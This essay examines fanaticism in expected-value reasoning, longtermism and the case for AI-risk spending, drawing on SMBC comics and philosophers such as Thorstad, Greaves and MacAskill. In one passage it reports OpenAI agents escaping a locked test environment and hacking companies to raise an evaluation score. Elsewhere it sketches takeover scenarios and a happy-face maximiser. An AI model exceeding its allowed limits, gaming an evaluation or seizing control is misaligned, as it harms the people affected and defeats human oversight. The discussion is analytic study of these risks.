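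In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on malaria nets, which will certainly prevent one death, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the research, and nothing else, would allow infinitely many blissful minds to exist. The idea comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, whose work is also behind philp's infinitely justified latte. The research has the higher expected value even if the chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson's own intuition about choosing the research is "surely not", but he defends that choice anyway.

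Few philosophers have joined Wilkinson in defending fanaticism. He lists Pascal, Parfit and Alan Hájek as notable exceptions, but thinks that even they mostly accepted fanatical verdicts because expected value theory implies them. The most common objection is that fanaticism is absurd. Wilkinson answers that people have terrible intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

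These are good reasons to distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd. They are also reasons to distrust some of the intuitions in its favor, because one popular argument for fanaticism relies on the intuition that a very small drop in probability hardly matters.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas tell that argument as a story. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on, multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 each time. Each swap looks excellent. After 693 swaps, the ticket still has an even chance of giving you 10^693 years. After 50,000, the chance that it works is below 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

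Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must have at least one of three features. A reckless theory recommends taking all the swaps, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. A timid theory at some point recommends refusing a slightly riskier ticket, no matter how much better the prize is. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option aside.

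Timidity is the natural choice for anyone who wants to refuse the mugger, and the simplest way to get it is to put an upper limit on value. If 10^693 happy years are already close to that limit, ten times as many can't be worth a noticeable risk. But if good things in distant galaxies count towards the limit, enough of them would leave little room for improvement here. Ending extreme poverty on Earth would then be trivial because aliens had wonderful lives a billion years ago. Wilkinson gives a version of this objection about ancient Egypt.

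Timidity is also hard to defend in cases without a drastic gamble. In one example, a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. It is then changed so that a win saves 10,000, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. This version is clearly better. Each further step multiplies the main prize by ten and takes one life off the smaller one. After 1,000 steps in all, the smaller prize saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 people. Every step was an improvement, but a timid theory may imply that the original raffle was at least as good as the final one.

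The mugger is the most famous problem for recklessness, but there are others. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any certain finite payoff. Another problem is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on for ever. Every prize is finite, but each adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore give up any prize they had won, however large, to play again.

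MacAskill had to face a shorter version of the devil's offer in his conversation with Tyler Cowen. A demon will double the world and its whole future with probability 51 per cent, and otherwise destroy everything. The expected value is 1.02 worlds, so the bet is worth taking on paper. Cowen reported that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a large donor to effective altruist causes, had said yes. MacAskill's intuition was to refuse, and he said he would want much better odds. Cowen offered 90 per cent, played 200 times. The chance of surviving all 200 rounds is

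0.9^200 ≈ 7 × 10^-10,

or about one in 1.4 billion, while the expected value is around 10^51 worlds. Good odds, repeated often enough, turn into a tiny chance of something vast.

Cowen's solution was to stop applying utilitarian reasoning to questions that large. MacAskill called moral theory a "train to crazy town" and agreed that he stops following it before infinite value, but he wouldn't stop just because the numbers are big. If saving ten lives is better than saving one, he asked, at what scale does that stop being true, a thousand lives or a million? He would rather look for the fault in how probability is traded against value. He also spreads his confidence over several moral views and looks for a compromise between them, which is one of his reasons for refusing the demon. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this may not be enough, because if he weighs the views by expected value, even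 a little confidence in a reckless one will make him reckless too.

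## Longtermism and the case for working on AI risk

MacAskill's problem with the demon is how much weight to give a small chance of something enormous. In another SMBC strip, "Longtermism", which Weinersmith posted on 7 September 2022, a woman doubts she has even a small chance of helping the far future. When a man asks her whether people should care about it, she says "Nah". It might be good, but she can't even act right for her own future. She has had nachos for three meals and it's only two o'clock, so what can she "plausibly offer people living around Proxima Centauri in the year 10,000"? When the man explains that he meant things like helping the environment, she asks, "Didn't we already use that up?"

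In the title text, Weinersmith tells anyone citing the argument to call it "Weinersmith's Nacho", a name that SMBC Wiki compares to Occam's razor.

### Weinersmith's Nacho

A philosopher who wanted to cite it might write it out like this:

1. People should try to improve the far future only if they are able to.
2. The woman can't look after her own future, which is close, familiar and hers.
3. Looking after strangers thousands of years away is harder.
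4. So she shouldn't try.

The woman admits that helping future people might be good, so she doesn't dispute their value. Her argument depends on the word "harder", which covers both weak will and ignorance. She presumably knew what she should have for lunch and ate nachos anyway, but she doesn't know what would help someone near Proxima Centauri.

Weak will is a poor objection. Nachos are hard to resist because she faces them at every meal, whereas she could set up a monthly donation in a few minutes and forget about it. Plenty of people with terrible diets give to charity. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make a similar comparison in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, likening humanity to "an imprudent teenager" whose choices about what to study matter mainly for the rest of the teenager's life. The teenager's imprudence is a reason to take those choices more seriously.

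Whole societies may be a harder case. The wiki's editors point out that the man's "we" means humanity, which has its own equivalent of the nachos. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, notes that short election cycles reward quick results and that each country would prefer to leave the cost of reducing global risks to the others.

The better objection is that we know too little about the far future. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) considers whether the future is so hard to predict that near-term effects should still decide what people do. Tarsney observes that political and economic experts often forecast badly, sometimes doing little better than chance. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* covers old forecasts of ten years or more, many of them too vague to score. The woman is being asked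 about a date nearly 8,000 years away. A critical essay from global dis:connect makes her complaint in academic language, accusing longtermism of a "structural inability to bridge the gap it invokes".

Greaves and MacAskill themselves acknowledge that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the benefits of science.

Their answer is to look for persistent states, conditions that the world tends to stay in once it gets there. Extinction is the clearest example. Someone who prevents it doesn't need to know what people near Proxima Centauri will want, only that there should be people in the future. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked more than 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, without having to predict anything about the people of the year 10,000.

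This answers the woman's question well, but people still have to know which work prevents extinction. They can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI, though they think it is too pessimistic to suppose that safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems right for most safety research, although Weinersmith's own worry about asteroid deflection shows that safety work can create dangers.

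The man's environmental example is useful to longtermists. Greaves and MacAskill point out that almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who aren't born yet, and they think governments clearly ought to act anyway.

### Five premises

Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as a claim about the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money or choose a career. In those decisions, they argue, the options that are close to best overall are also close to best for the far future, and do much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to begin after perhaps 100 years.

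To get from there to AI, a longtermist can use five premises. The strips joke about some of them much more than others.

| Premise | Strips that touch it |
|---|---|
| Future people count as much as present people | The trolley and the 501 unconceived children |
| There could be astronomically many of them | The thousand Einsteins; "Longtermism", which takes settlers near another star for granted |
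| AI could cause extinction or a lasting loss | The smiling machine, and Felix's computer in passing |
| Work done now makes this less likely | "Longtermism" |
| People should maximise expected value | The drowning child, Felix, "Existence" and the EVM strip |

For the size of the future, the usual starting point is a 2013 estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes in order to attack. Bostrom imagined a billion people on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes

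10^9 × 10^7 = 10^16 lives.

If the future holds 10^16 lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would be worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom considered this estimate of future lives conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Another of his estimates is 10^52 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 future lives as their main estimate but also try 10^14, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent or more, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, or 10^-12 for each $100. Even with only 10^14 future lives, $100 is worth an expected 100 lives, compared with 0.025 if spent on malaria nets.

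They describe two ways the catastrophe could happen. An AI system might improve itself until it far exceeds human abilities, then gather resources and remove whatever threatens its goals, including people. Or a dictator might get such a system first, use AI police and soldiers to make rebellion impossible, and hand power to an AI successor that never dies. Either future could contain enormous numbers of minds, so preventing it would mean making their lives go better, a goal that appeals even to many people who see no value in creating extra happy people.

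In 2021 this premise rested mostly on argument. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents had pursued a goal past the limits people had set, though on a scale far short of world domination. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

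### Thorstad's arithmetic

Thorstad grants total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument but disputes the multiplication. When Bostrom multiplies 10^-8 by 10^16, he treats anyone who averts a catastrophe as having secured the full billion years. But surviving this century only gets humanity to the next one, which has risks of its own. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of lasting ten million centuries is (1 − r)^10,000,000. That chance reaches 10^-8 only if r is below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times that limit.

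With a constant risk, the expected number of centuries still to come is (1 − r) ÷ r. At 20 per cent that is four. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives shrink to about 4 × 10^9, fewer than the number of people alive today, and the chance that anyone is around in the year 10,000 is less than one in 50 million. Thorstad's formula also gives a new value for cutting this century's risk by 10^-8:

10^-8 × 10^9 ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives,

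instead of a hundred million. If the risk were 0.1 per cent per century, the answer would be 10,000 lives. So the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less they should expect to gain by preventing one catastrophe, because another will probably come along soon.

Thorstad applies this to a proposal for spending $250 billion on biosecurity. In one of the original models, the spending would buy a year of life for $18 to $50. Adding a 20 per cent background risk raises the price to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century, the price becomes $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

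He also doubts that so many future people will be born. Birth rates in most rich countries have been below replacement for decades. If the worldwide rate settles at 1.66 children per woman, one projection puts the number of people still to be born at only 20 to 30 billion. The space-settlement estimates remain much larger. At 20 per cent risk per century, Thorstad's recalculated Milky Way scenario still contains 4 × 10^25 lives, though only because he generously assumes that the galaxy's population is spread evenly over time instead of starting small.

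The obvious reply is that the risk won't stay constant. If humanity gets through a "time of perils" and reaches safety, saving it now could be worth a great deal, depending on how long the perils last. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century during the perils and 0.01 per cent afterwards. Thorstad calculates that reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries of human life at the present level if the perils last two centuries, three if they last 20 centuries, and a tenth of one if they last 50. He compares this to having a 20 per cent daily chance of dying. Someone who faces it for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but someone who faces it for a year might as well enjoy the time they have.

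Much therefore depends on why the perils would end. Toby Ord hopes that humanity will mature by acquiring virtues such as prudence, patience and self-discipline. Thorstad wants more detail about how that would happen, and the woman with the nachos would probably agree. Her weak will did not excuse her as an individual, but if humanity shares it, the risk would stay high, which is a serious problem for longtermists.

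Thorstad mentions only in a footnote that advanced AI could itself end the perils. This is a big omission if the question is whether to work on AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats AI as a risk that humanity may face only once, unlike nuclear war, which could happen in any year. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other dangers. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 to 10 per cent, which it acknowledges is a subjective judgement.

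The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies more bluntly in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. Together, these make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, which hardly matters when the starting number is 10^52. The blogger applies the same reasoning to falling birth rates, if there is even a 1 per cent chance that people eventually fill the universe.

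That works against anyone who maximises expected value without limit, as Thorstad's opponents usually do. It won't persuade someone who has already refused Pascal's mugger, since it relies on the same willingness to let a huge number outweigh a small probability. The once-only reply is more persuasive because 5 per cent isn't tiny, though that figure is also a guess. Tarsney similarly concluded that longtermists may have to rely on claims about the world that are believable but far from obvious, or accept some fanaticism.

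### Only the people alive now

The numbers are much smaller, and easier to argue about, if future people are left out altogether. About 8.2 billion people are alive. Cutting the risk that all of them die by one in a million saves

8.2 × 10^9 × 10^-6 = 8,200 lives

in expectation. At GiveWell's rate of about $5,000 per life, saving that many people would cost $41 million, so the cut is a bargain at anything less. This argument also has a ceiling. No mugger can win it by adding zeros, because there are only 8.2 billion people to threaten.

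Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures don't quite make the case. Their $1 billion reduces risk by one in 100,000, which saves 82,000 living people at about $12,200 each, more than twice GiveWell's price. But they chose a deliberately low 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and recent estimates are far higher. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. In July 2026 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, described experts as split between a 2 to 20 per cent chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90 per cent. If destroying civilisation means killing everyone, the cost per living person saved comes out as follows:

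| Chance of catastrophe | If $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes | If it prevents 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,200 | $122,000 |
| 2% | $610 | $6,100 |
| 10% | $122 | $1,220 |
| 20% | $61 | $610 |

The case for working on AI risk therefore doesn't depend on people someday living near Proxima Centauri. But it assumes that the spending works, and no one has measured whether $1 billion prevents one catastrophe in a hundred, one in a thousand, or none. The table also somewhat favors AI spending over malaria charities, because many people alive today will die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, and malaria charities mostly save young children, who have more years left to live than the average adult.

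A letter from AI company staff gives some idea of which argument people in the industry use in public. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In the full text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories do not mention extinction, unborn generations or the number of people who might ever live. They wrote that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that "society at large" might need to buy time.

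That is an appeal to people alive now, but it doesn't imply that the signatories reject longtermism. Mowshowitz thought they had left the full danger unstated on purpose, so that people with different views of it could sign. Their individual comments were also mostly about the near future. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". The comment closest in subject to Proxima Centauri came from an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy and hoped for "a thousand beautiful futures" in a galaxy that humans would share with many superintelligences.

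### The happy face

In Weinersmith's strip no. 5255, a machine that appears as a happy face in the sky offers to optimise people for happiness. "Basically any change would improve me!" one person says. The machine has worked out that it takes precisely 429 particles to make the smallest thing that can feel happiness and nothing else, and it turns the Earth into copies of that thing. It converts people first so that they won't be sad while it takes apart the sun, the moon and the planets, not because they are special. Then it leaves for Alpha Centauri, and once it has converted the whole universe it will convert itself. SMBC Wiki has only a bot's transcript of the strip, which renders "happiness" as "wappiness", but the plot is clear enough.

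The machine asks permission and even considers people's feelings when deciding the order of events. It doesn't malfunction or turn against anyone. But people wanted to be happier, while the machine's goal was to produce as much happiness as possible, with or without them. Bostrom's well-known example of the same problem is a machine that maximises paperclips, which also has a reason to settle the stars because more resources mean more paperclips.

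Hardly anyone thinks a universe of paperclips would be good, but a total utilitarian who equates welfare with pleasure might have to approve of the happy face. If the 429 particles are atoms, the Earth's roughly 10^50 atoms would make more than 10^47 happy things, which exceeds the 10^45 lives in Greaves and MacAskill's largest scenario. Anyone who finds this horrifying must think that something besides the amount of happiness matters, perhaps that particular people survive, or that they have friends, projects and some unhappiness. They would also have to specify all of this in the machine's goal before switching the machine on. The joke about maximising happiness is therefore also a warning about AI, though it isn't evidence that anyone will build such a machine.

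Proxima Centauri belongs to the same star system as Alpha Centauri. At a tenth of the speed of light, the happy face would get there in just over 40 years, and nobody would be living there in the year 10,000. The woman with the nachos could help the people who would otherwise live there by saying no when the face asks, even if she knew nothing else about them.
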